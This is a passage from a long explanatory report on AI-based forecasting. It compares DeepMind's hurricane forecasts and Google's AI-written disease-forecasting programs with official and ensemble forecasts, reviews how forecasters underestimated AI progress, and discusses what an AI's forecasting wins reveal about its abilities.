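| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 59 |

DeepMind's track errors were 15% to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead, though the report describes its advantage on track as slight. Official track errors at those lead times have fallen by about 75% in two decades, so a gain of that size equals two or three years of progress. The American global physical model did far worse than either, with an average error of 362 nautical miles at five days.

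In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind and the NHC predicted storm tracks equally well up to a day ahead. Beyond that, DeepMind was more accurate, with track errors 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. But its wind errors were between 8% and 27% larger than the NHC's at every lead time.

These samples contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic came from at most 11 storms, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same errors. This may be why DeepMind's advantage appeared at different lead times in the two oceans. The 3% difference at five days in the Atlantic is too small to be meaningful, and the HCCA consensus beat both forecasts there. The finding that DeepMind's track forecasts were better overall is more reliable because it held in both oceans.

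NHC forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions before issuing their own. If they had simply copied those predictions, their average track error in the Atlantic would have been smaller at every lead time up to four days. But they could not have known this at the start of the model's first season. Some of the gap reflects the NHC's preference for changing its forecasts gradually, which slightly reduces accuracy.

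Forecasters' judgment seems to help most when a storm strengthens suddenly. The NHC defines rapid intensification as an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and about a tenth of its Atlantic forecasts in 2025 involved one. Between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models did. Most of that period predates DeepMind's model, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether forecasters still have this advantage over it.

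DeepMind and the NHC both accurately forecast the track of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. According to slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, DeepMind's track forecasts were as accurate as the official ones or slightly better. The official track forecast made four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles.

### The 2026 season so far

Franklin's figures for 2026 run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model again beat the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it was about level with the NHC, and HCCA did best. The model's five-day track lead in 2025 was only about 6% when the Atlantic and eastern Pacific results are combined in the same way, so its advantage seems to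 have grown. The 2026 figures are preliminary, and the NHC did not publish its official review of the 2025 season until the end of March.

DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its predictions jumped around as the storm's path shifted east. The official forecast moved steadily in the right direction, and Franklin thought it had settled on the correct track sooner. That matters more to people deciding whether to issue a warning than a small difference in average error.

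### How the hospital forecast hubs work

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates forecast hubs for COVID-19, flu and RSV. Every week, teams from universities, companies and government agencies predict new hospital admissions in each state for that week and up to three weeks after it. For each prediction, they give 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If a team's 90% quantile for Ohio is 400, the team thinks there is a 90% chance of fewer than 400 admissions.

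The hub then combines the submissions into an ensemble forecast, usually by taking the median at each quantile. If three teams give 90% quantiles of 180, 200 and 400, the ensemble's is 200, so one extreme forecast has little effect. In the week of 11 November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups. It predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 flu admissions nationally for the week ending 28 November, a wide range for a forecast less than three weeks ahead.

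The CDC's flu ensemble is hard to beat, even though many of the models it combines are weak. In the 2021–22 season, only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). Yet *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

The hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score, for which lower is better. Each pair of quantiles forms an interval, and the penalty for an interval is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a multiple of the distance by which it missed. For an 80% interval, the multiple is ten. A team that gives an 80% interval of 100 to 200 admissions gets a penalty of 100 if there are 150 admissions, and 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 if there are 230. The full score is a weighted average of the penalties for 11 intervals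 and the error of the median. A forecaster who gave a single number with no uncertainty would get a score equal to the size of the error.

### An AI that writes forecasting programs

In 2025 a team at Google tested whether an AI could write programs that beat the COVID-19 ensemble. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a system called ERA, which works in a loop:

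1. A language model reads a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, often with a summary of a known method, and writes a program.
2. ERA runs the program on past weeks and scores its forecasts.
3. ERA chooses a program to improve, favouring those with high scores and those it has rarely tried to change.
4. The language model rewrites that program, and the loop starts again.

ERA tried 2,000 programs in each COVID-19 run. It keeps the old ones, so it can go back to an earlier version when a series of changes stops helping.

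The researchers gave ERA short public descriptions of eight models that teams had submitted to the hub. ERA produced its own version of each, and six of the eight beat the originals. The researchers then had it combine pairs of these models, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both of the models they came from. In all, 14 programs beat the hub's ensemble: ten hybrids, three programs based on ideas from other Google AI tools, and one version of an existing model.

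That contest covered only three weeks in April 2025, and the researchers ran it after those weeks had passed. The programs also shared many of their methods, so their 14 wins are much weaker evidence than 14 independent wins would be.

A separate backtest covered the whole 2024–25 season. For each period, ERA picked a program using the previous six weeks of data and then made its forecast. Its average score was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the ensemble's 29.1.

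### Revised data

Hospitals often report late or correct their figures. Suppose a state's latest count was 80 admissions when the hub teams made their forecasts, and the hospitals later revised it to 120. The teams would have had to extrapolate from 80, but ERA's programs, which used data downloaded in May 2025, would have started from 120. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored such differences but did not estimate their effect.

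In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts and grouped them by how much the latest count later changed. A relative score below 1 means ERA beat the ensemble.

| Later revision to the latest count | ERA's score relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
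| More than 25% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble did equally well where the data hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage, and in those nine, misleading early figures had made the ensemble's forecasts badly wrong. Forecasts made on 28 December 2024, when holidays had delayed reporting, accounted for 28% of the total advantage.

Leakage clearly explains most of ERA's gain, and Bracher and Funk conclude that it explains virtually all of it, but a small real advantage is still possible. ERA was 6% ahead in the 61% of cases with revisions of 10% or less. When Bracher and Funk instead grouped cases by the number of patients added or removed, ERA was only 2% ahead in the 61% with the smallest revisions. Rerunning ERA with the data available at the time would settle whether it has a real advantage. Even a tie with the ensemble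 would have been a good result, since most expert teams fail to beat it.

### The live season

Google began submitting flu forecasts to the CDC's hub in November 2025, and COVID-19 and RSV forecasts soon afterwards, according to Google Research (2026). Forecasts made during a live season can't use later revisions to the data, so this kind of leakage cannot occur. The team also switched from picking one AI-written program to combining several in an ensemble.

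*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ensemble consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensemble for all three viruses. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) adds that it had the best season-averaged accuracy of any entry for each virus. It had little past RSV data to learn from.

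Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who produces the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is also a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the study. That is a conflict of interest, but the teams submit their forecasts publicly before the outcomes are known. Bracher and Funk, who criticized the earlier backtest, call the live performance convincing.

CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google among its contributing teams, so the flu ensemble may have included the Google forecasts it was compared with, though one entry among dozens would hardly change a median. A larger limitation is that the live test covers only one winter, and a model's relative performance can vary a great deal from year to year. Google was not on the CDC's list of flu contributors in mid-November 2026, so it is unclear whether there will be a second season to compare.

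### What the AI did in each case

DeepMind's network makes the weather forecast itself, but people designed the network. In the hospital case, the language model wrote programs to estimate how many patients Ohio's hospitals would admit, rather than making the estimates itself. It built the programs mostly from familiar methods. The best hybrids usually started with seasonal averages or recent trends and added a more complex method, such as a model of how infections spread. The language model's achievement was finding good combinations by trying thousands of programs, far more than a team of epidemiologists could write by hand.

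ERA's results depend on its search as well as on the language model. On a flu task where lower scores are better, the best of 1,000 separate attempts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92, while ERA scored 73 with the same model. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, ERA scored 93. These scores come from the same data ERA used to improve its programs, so they probably overstate how accurate the programs would be in a new season. Dorfman and Brenner report that the same approach matched or beat a commercial consensus forecast of US retail sales.

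### Why politics is different

Forecasting whether a government will fall, like forecasting a hurricane, requires weighing incomplete evidence and stating how uncertain the outcome is, and the unusual cases often matter most. But ERA could score each program on hundreds of past forecasts because 52 states and territories report new figures each week, whereas there have been only five US presidential elections in the past twenty years. A search through thousands of programs would easily find one that fitted all five by chance. Language models that answer data questions benefit from similarly long records.

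The process also has to stay much the same for old records to be useful. The physics of the atmosphere is the same as it was 45 years ago, even though the climate has warmed, while parties, voting rules and alliances change. People also react to forecasts. A party that expects to lose may replace its leader, and traders who notice a profitable pattern in election markets will trade on it until it disappears. The NHC reacts to DeepMind's forecasts too, but it uses them to improve its own.

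Epidemics fall in between. A forecast of a severe winter can persuade people to get vaccinated, and a new variant can make last year's pattern misleading. The CDC warns that its flu ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend. In August 2025 it published a longer-range outlook for the coming winter. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak fell within the expected range, but that the individual viruses did not behave as its experts had expected.

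## Forecasts of AI progress

A question can be fast-moving because news arrives quickly or because the process behind the news is changing. Forecasters get new information about a hurricane every few hours, but records of old storms still help them predict new ones. AI companies keep changing how they build and train their systems, so base rates (how often something happened or how fast it grew in the past) can mislead people who forecast AI. Since 2025, superforecasters, AI researchers and the public have mostly expected slower progress than actually occurred. AI forecasters seem to have made the same mistake, though there is much less evidence about them.

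### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025.

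| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
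| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario written to describe unusually rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Even that scenario underestimated company earnings, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

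AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on the optimists. By September its editors had graded five famous predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Under this kind of grading, a prediction that comes true a year late is wrong, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The editors also pick the predictions that attract the most attention, which are probably bolder than most that company leaders make.

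Todd scored several forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find. If AI reaches 94% in September, a forecast of 32% by December has already failed, but a forecast that is too high cannot fail until December. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. But early scoring can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything, since most correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

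### A group that did better

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from around the start of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
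| Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on several tests, and their errors included both overestimates and underestimates. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, answering the LEAP survey about eight months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of that panel expected less. Some of the difference may come from how the two surveys defined the score, but a group that based its forecasts on recent progress, without discounting it, clearly could be about right.

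Timing helped them too. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the median forecast for the end of 2025, among people who answered before the announcement, was out of date by the end of 2024.

A jump like that makes it hard to say what the trend is. Suppose someone at the end of 2025, when the score was 40.7%, wanted to predict the score for September 2026. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so working with odds makes sense. A score of 2% is odds of 0.02 and a score of 40.7% is odds of 0.69, so the odds rose about 34-fold during the year. Nine more months at that pace would take them to 9.6, or a score of 91%. But if the year started from o3's 24%, the odds only about doubled, and the same method gives 55%. The actual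 score was 94%. Both starting points date from December 2024, and the record alone could not show which one to use.

Forecasters who did well one year could still be wrong the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421, but writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that a forecast she made in mid-January 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The forecast was about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time.

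### The 5% forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September, although formal validation could take several years.

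Earlier forecasts had been lower still:

- In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. If the chance is the same every year, that is roughly 2% a year.
- *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, or about 6% a year. Their question also counted AI that substantially helped people to solve a problem.
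- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

With about half of 2026 left, the summer forecasters' 5% chance corresponded to about 10% a year. People had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, or about 4% a year, so the forecast was well above the historical rate but still far too low. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the result, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

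Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. This one result cannot refute them, because events with a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty. A solution in 2026 was ten times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 5%, but only twice as likely if it was 10%. The case that something went wrong with the forecasts therefore depends on the other misses.

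### Forecasts of when AI would match the best forecasters

People have also underestimated AI forecasters. When the Metaculus Cup opened in June 2025, participants expected the best bot to score 40% of the top humans' average score. Mantic's bot scored more than 80%. The Cup rewards early and frequent forecasts as well as accurate ones, so participants may have underestimated a bot's ability to earn points more than its ability to forecast.

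Later that year the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. To see who was closer, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best AI scores on ForecastBench, which were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. The line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. When they updated the estimate in January 2026, the overall date was unchanged, and they expected parity in June on data questions and in August on market questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on data questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that they had probably reached parity overall. If so, parity came only a few months earlier than the straight line had projected.

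Metaculus's own extrapolation gave a later date, June 2027. The best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, and new models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the gap would take about 18 months to close. But this extrapolation is based on simple bots that use one standard prompt. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to nine months of progress, which would move the date for the best bots to around September 2026, close to the ForecastBench date. Wilson reports a near-tie between the Pros and a team of ten bots that summer, which fits the earlier date better, although the team should do better than any one of its bots.

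The LEAP panel expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench. In forecasts the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. All three dates are later than the January extrapolation's interval, which ended in November 2027. July's result was probably a tie, not a clear win, so none of the three forecasts is wrong yet, but they now look too late.

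The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the post left out what the superforecasters thought an AI win would mean. According to the full report, many respondents expected AI to do well on data-rich questions and struggle with geopolitics. Some superforecasters also expected an early win because of the benchmark's design, citing the age of the human forecasts and the number of AI systems entering every two weeks. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

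Good Judgment is right that the blog post gave a misleading impression, because a person can expect AI to pass a test soon and also think the test is easy. Superforecasters did give the earliest date, so the institute's statement was still accurate on that point. Their doubts about the benchmark also make it more surprising that even that date was late, since AI should pass a test early if it can do so by luck or through easy access to data.

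### Why the forecasts were too low

The best-supported explanation for the human errors is that forecasters relied too much on an assumption of slow change. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That compromise is sensible when nobody knows which trend will hold, but it is too slow if the new one does. Many of the 421 survey respondents similarly expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in 2025, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

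Some forecasters also assumed a limit that AI soon passed. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped that doubt once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI. Six years before ChatGPT, a survey asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their predictions "just right" overall. Forecasters also don't underestimate every technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally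 accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. A general habit of expecting little change would not produce that pattern. One test of the explanation would be to write down a simple extrapolation for each measure in advance and see whether it keeps beating the forecasters, as one has done once on ForecastBench.

AI forecasters are also limited by training data that end months before they make a forecast. Those data may include thousands of pages about what earlier models could not do and very little about current systems. Web search should reduce the problem, but the model still has to give a few recent pages more weight than everything it learned in training. Developers could test for this problem by giving the same questions and search results to similar models with different training cutoffs. If old data make models underestimate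 AI progress, those with later cutoffs should give higher and more accurate forecasts.

People can also start from old information. The 2025 survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The old figure only partly explains why forecasts were too low. Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

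Copying could explain why people and machines both gave 5%, though not why the people were wrong. An AI forecaster that finds human forecasts online and stays close to them will repeat their errors, so the two forecasts amount to little more than one opinion. One could test for this by running the same system with and without access to other people's forecasts, as the institute does with market prices on ForecastBench. If the system gave 5% only when it could see those forecasts, copying would be the likely cause.

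The remaining possibility is that a single piece of bad luck affected many questions. Scores in mathematics, programming and computer use tend to rise together, so one unexpected improvement in AI models can make all the forecasts too low. The chance of ten outcomes all landing above well-judged median forecasts would be 1 in 1,024 if the outcomes were independent, but 1 in 2 if they all depended entirely on the same improvement.

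Forecasts from separate periods give better evidence than more forecasts from the same period. The 2022 tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and Cotra's forecasts date from January 2026. Forecasts from all three periods were too low, which is hard to explain by a single surprise.

Forecasters' revisions could also help to settle the matter. People who use all their information should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to raise a forecast next month, they should raise it now. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. A single surprise would produce one such rise, but if the panel keeps revising upwards in survey after survey, its members are still reacting too slowly.

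## What beating the crowd shows about an AI's abilities

An AI forecaster can beat the crowd for several reasons, and its score alone doesn't show which ones apply. It may have found facts that the crowd missed, or used the same facts with fewer random errors. It may also have avoided a mistake that most people make, covered questions that nobody had time for, or judged an unfamiliar situation better. These abilities help on different questions. For example, reading more gives an AI no advantage where there is nothing to read, and making fewer random errors helps little against a crowd whose median forecast already has few of them.

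| Possible source of the win | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Finding more information | Remove search, or give every forecaster the same documents |
| Fewer random errors | Repeat each question, and compare single runs with their average |
| Correcting a steady bias | Correct the crowd's past bias with a formula, then see if the AI still wins |
| Covering more questions | Score everyone on the same randomly chosen questions |
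| Judging a new situation | Ask about events without close precedent, with the market price hidden |

### What such tests have found

*AIA Forecaster* reports that removing search from Bridgewater's system worsened its ForecastBench score from 0.114 to 0.123. Much of the benefit of search came from letting the model choose each query after reading the results of the last one. With three queries written in advance, the system scored 0.117. Removing search does more harm in experiments that also hide the market price, because the price already reflects much of the news.

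Models with similar access to information can still differ in how they use it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* used a language model to grade other models' reasoning from 0 to 4, and human graders mostly agreed with its scores. GPT-5 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same on extracting evidence and 0.12 apart on choosing sources, but 0.95 apart on combining the evidence. Tao and colleagues found that missing information explained far more of the models' losses to the market than misreading did. Both findings can be true, because models that all miss the same facts can lose to the market for that reason and still differ from one another in how well they reason.

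An AI can make a larger total profit than a person by finding more mispriced contracts, even if its edge on each bet is smaller. Suppose a person finds 20 such contracts with an expected return of 5% each, while a program finds 1,000 with an expected return of 1%. The person has five times the edge per bet, but if both bet $100 on each contract, the person's expected profit is $100 and the program's is $1,000.

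The language model may also contribute little to a win. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that gains can come from search, prompts, averaging or an ordinary statistical model in the same system. In some cases, removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

The ability to judge new situations is the hardest to test, because unprecedented events are rare and researchers can't easily agree on which ones qualify. Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that there is less evidence about how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events than about how they handle elections and wars. The Millennium Prize question, where the forecast for a solution was 5%, was of this kind, and neither people nor AI forecasters did well on it.

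### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate how much of a difference in accuracy comes from bias, how much from information and how much from noise. Its example is the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which is 25%.

- Someone who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These changes follow the outcome, so they reflect information.
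- Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% before any toss. This is bias.
- Someone who sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss also alternates between 50% and 0%, but the changes have nothing to do with the outcome. This is noise.

Always answering 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The informed forecaster's expected score is 0.125 and the noisy one's is 0.25, even though both give the same two answers equally often.

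For real events, the model imagines adding up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that does not exist yet, into one number, Z*. The event happens if Z* is positive. A forecaster sees only some of this evidence, along with some that is irrelevant, and arrives at a different number, Z. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

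Information runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a forecaster without bias or noise would predict perfectly. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them. It requires forecasts of many events, because a single wrong forecast doesn't show whether bias or noise caused the error.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before each outcome and defined "yes" as a change from the status quo.

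| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The untrained forecasters expected too much change. By the model's estimate, about 20% of the events happened, so someone who answered 20% every time would have scored 0.16 and beaten them.

The superforecasters' expected error was lower than the untrained group's by 23.5% because of less noise, 15.0% because of less bias and 8.1% because of more information. Half of the improvement came from being less erratic. Satopää and colleagues conclude that "discipline may matter more than creativity". A short course in probability also improved forecasts, almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce bias.

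The same estimates suggest that an AI could match the superforecasters by avoiding bias and noise, but would have to know more than they did to beat them by a wide margin. In the model's formula for the expected Brier score, the untrained group scores about 0.25 and the superforecasters 0.13. Without bias or noise, the untrained group would also reach 0.13, even with only half the superforecasters' information. But removing the superforecasters' own bias and noise would improve their score only to 0.10. Most of their error comes from information they did not have, some of which nobody could have had at the time.

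These figures are rough, since the formula gives both groups worse scores than they achieved. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, and may count some errors it fails to describe as noise too.

### The same model applied to AI

Two of the model's creators, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, have since helped apply it to language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an open-weight OpenAI model on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different scoring rule for each copy, and tested them on 965 others. The copies all read the same summaries of earlier news and could not search, so differences in the information component reflect how well they used evidence rather than how much they found.

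| Trained on | Brier score, single runs | Brier score, median of five runs | Gain from less bias | Gain from less noise | Gain from more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The gains are percentages of the original model's expected score. The two copies were almost equally accurate, but one had gained more information and the other had become steadier. When the researchers repeated the training three times, the order of the two average scores reversed, but this difference remained. The noisier copy gained more from taking the median of five runs, so it would suit a system that can make repeated forecasts.

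Reducing bias was the largest source of improvement for both copies, whereas reducing noise was the largest for the superforecasters. *OptimismBench* (2026) also found consistent biases in language models. Of the 16 models it tested, 14 leaned towards good outcomes and two, both from Anthropic, leaned towards bad ones. These biases disappeared when the prompt stated how often the event happens, but the models only had to repeat that number, so this is weak evidence that the biases can be corrected.

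*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) attributes 2% to 9% of models' squared error to bias and the rest to variance. Developers couldn't necessarily remove that variance by averaging more runs. For example, a perfect forecaster of coin tosses has no bias, so all of its error is variance, but none of that error is avoidable.

The type of crowd also affects what a win shows. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. An AI could therefore beat a typical individual just by being less noisy. Averaging a large group's forecasts already removes most of the noise, so an AI that beats that average is more likely to have better information or less bias.

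### Research in place of judgment

Robert de Neufville used to doubt that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, partly because its judgment was worse. People learn from living how things tend to go, and language models lack that knowledge. De Neufville still thinks their judgment is generally worse, but he now thinks judgment matters less than he had assumed. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI doesn't need such shortcuts.

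De Neufville's examples are the Amharic election results and Vatican newsletters that Preseen's system read. A person with one evening to forecast an Ethiopian election might instead rely on a general sense of how ruling parties perform. He argues that with enough research of this kind, an AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis.

The argument is convincing for questions like these, where somebody has written down a relevant fact, but weaker when the outcome depends on a decision a president has not yet made. Using historical frequencies also requires judgment about which past cases are similar enough to count, and forecasts of AI progress went wrong partly for this reason. De Neufville himself says that AI systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make.

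Researchers could test the argument by giving skilled forecasters everything the AI had found and asking for their own forecasts. If the forecasters matched the AI, its advantage would have come from research. If they still lost, the AI would also be better at weighing the evidence. If they beat it, human judgment would still be worth adding to the AI's forecasts.

### The case that people are near the limit

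More research improves a forecast only if it can reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it mostly cannot in geopolitics, because chance causes much of the error and people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

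They add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. This is a large gap in the prediction, because if an AI beat a team of experts only by being better calibrated, people could disagree about whether the result refuted the prediction or just reflected a minor human weakness.

Studies of people's lives give the argument some support. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used survey data to predict six outcomes for children and their families. The best entries did only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes at age 15, such as household income and whether a child had been suspended from school. For each outcome, the team trained up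 to 15,160 models on data from birth to age nine. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex methods usually did little better than a very simple one.

The result does not show that the outcomes were unpredictable in principle. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) separates irreducible error from learning error. If two children have identical survey records but only one is later suspended, no model using those records can predict both outcomes correctly, so some error is irreducible. Learning error arises when a model fails to find the best rule in its data. It was probably substantial here, since Cantrell and colleagues had thousands of variables but only 2,121 families.

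Error is irreducible only for a given set of information. A teacher's notes, for example, might distinguish the two children. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, conclude that nobody can know how close a forecast is to the practical limit of accuracy. The role of information favours de Neufville's argument, because an AI that reads Amharic election results has more of it than most of its human competitors. The life-outcome models were limited to the survey.

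Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* adds that political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts because governments react to one another's moves. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that people already make the best possible political forecasts.

### Alexander's reply

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, also expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets for American sports and film revenues were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. But he rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's wider conclusion that people are near the limit in most fields. He thinks AI will far exceed people at most things and that forecasting is an exception.

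Alexander puts the chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he argues that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's sports data, informed forecasts beat a 50% guess by about 0.04 in Brier score. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the Pros beat it by 0.13. This difference is a good reason not to apply the sports result to politics. But a 50% guess scores 0.25, so the Pros still have an error of about 0.12, and the dispute is about how much of that anyone could remove.

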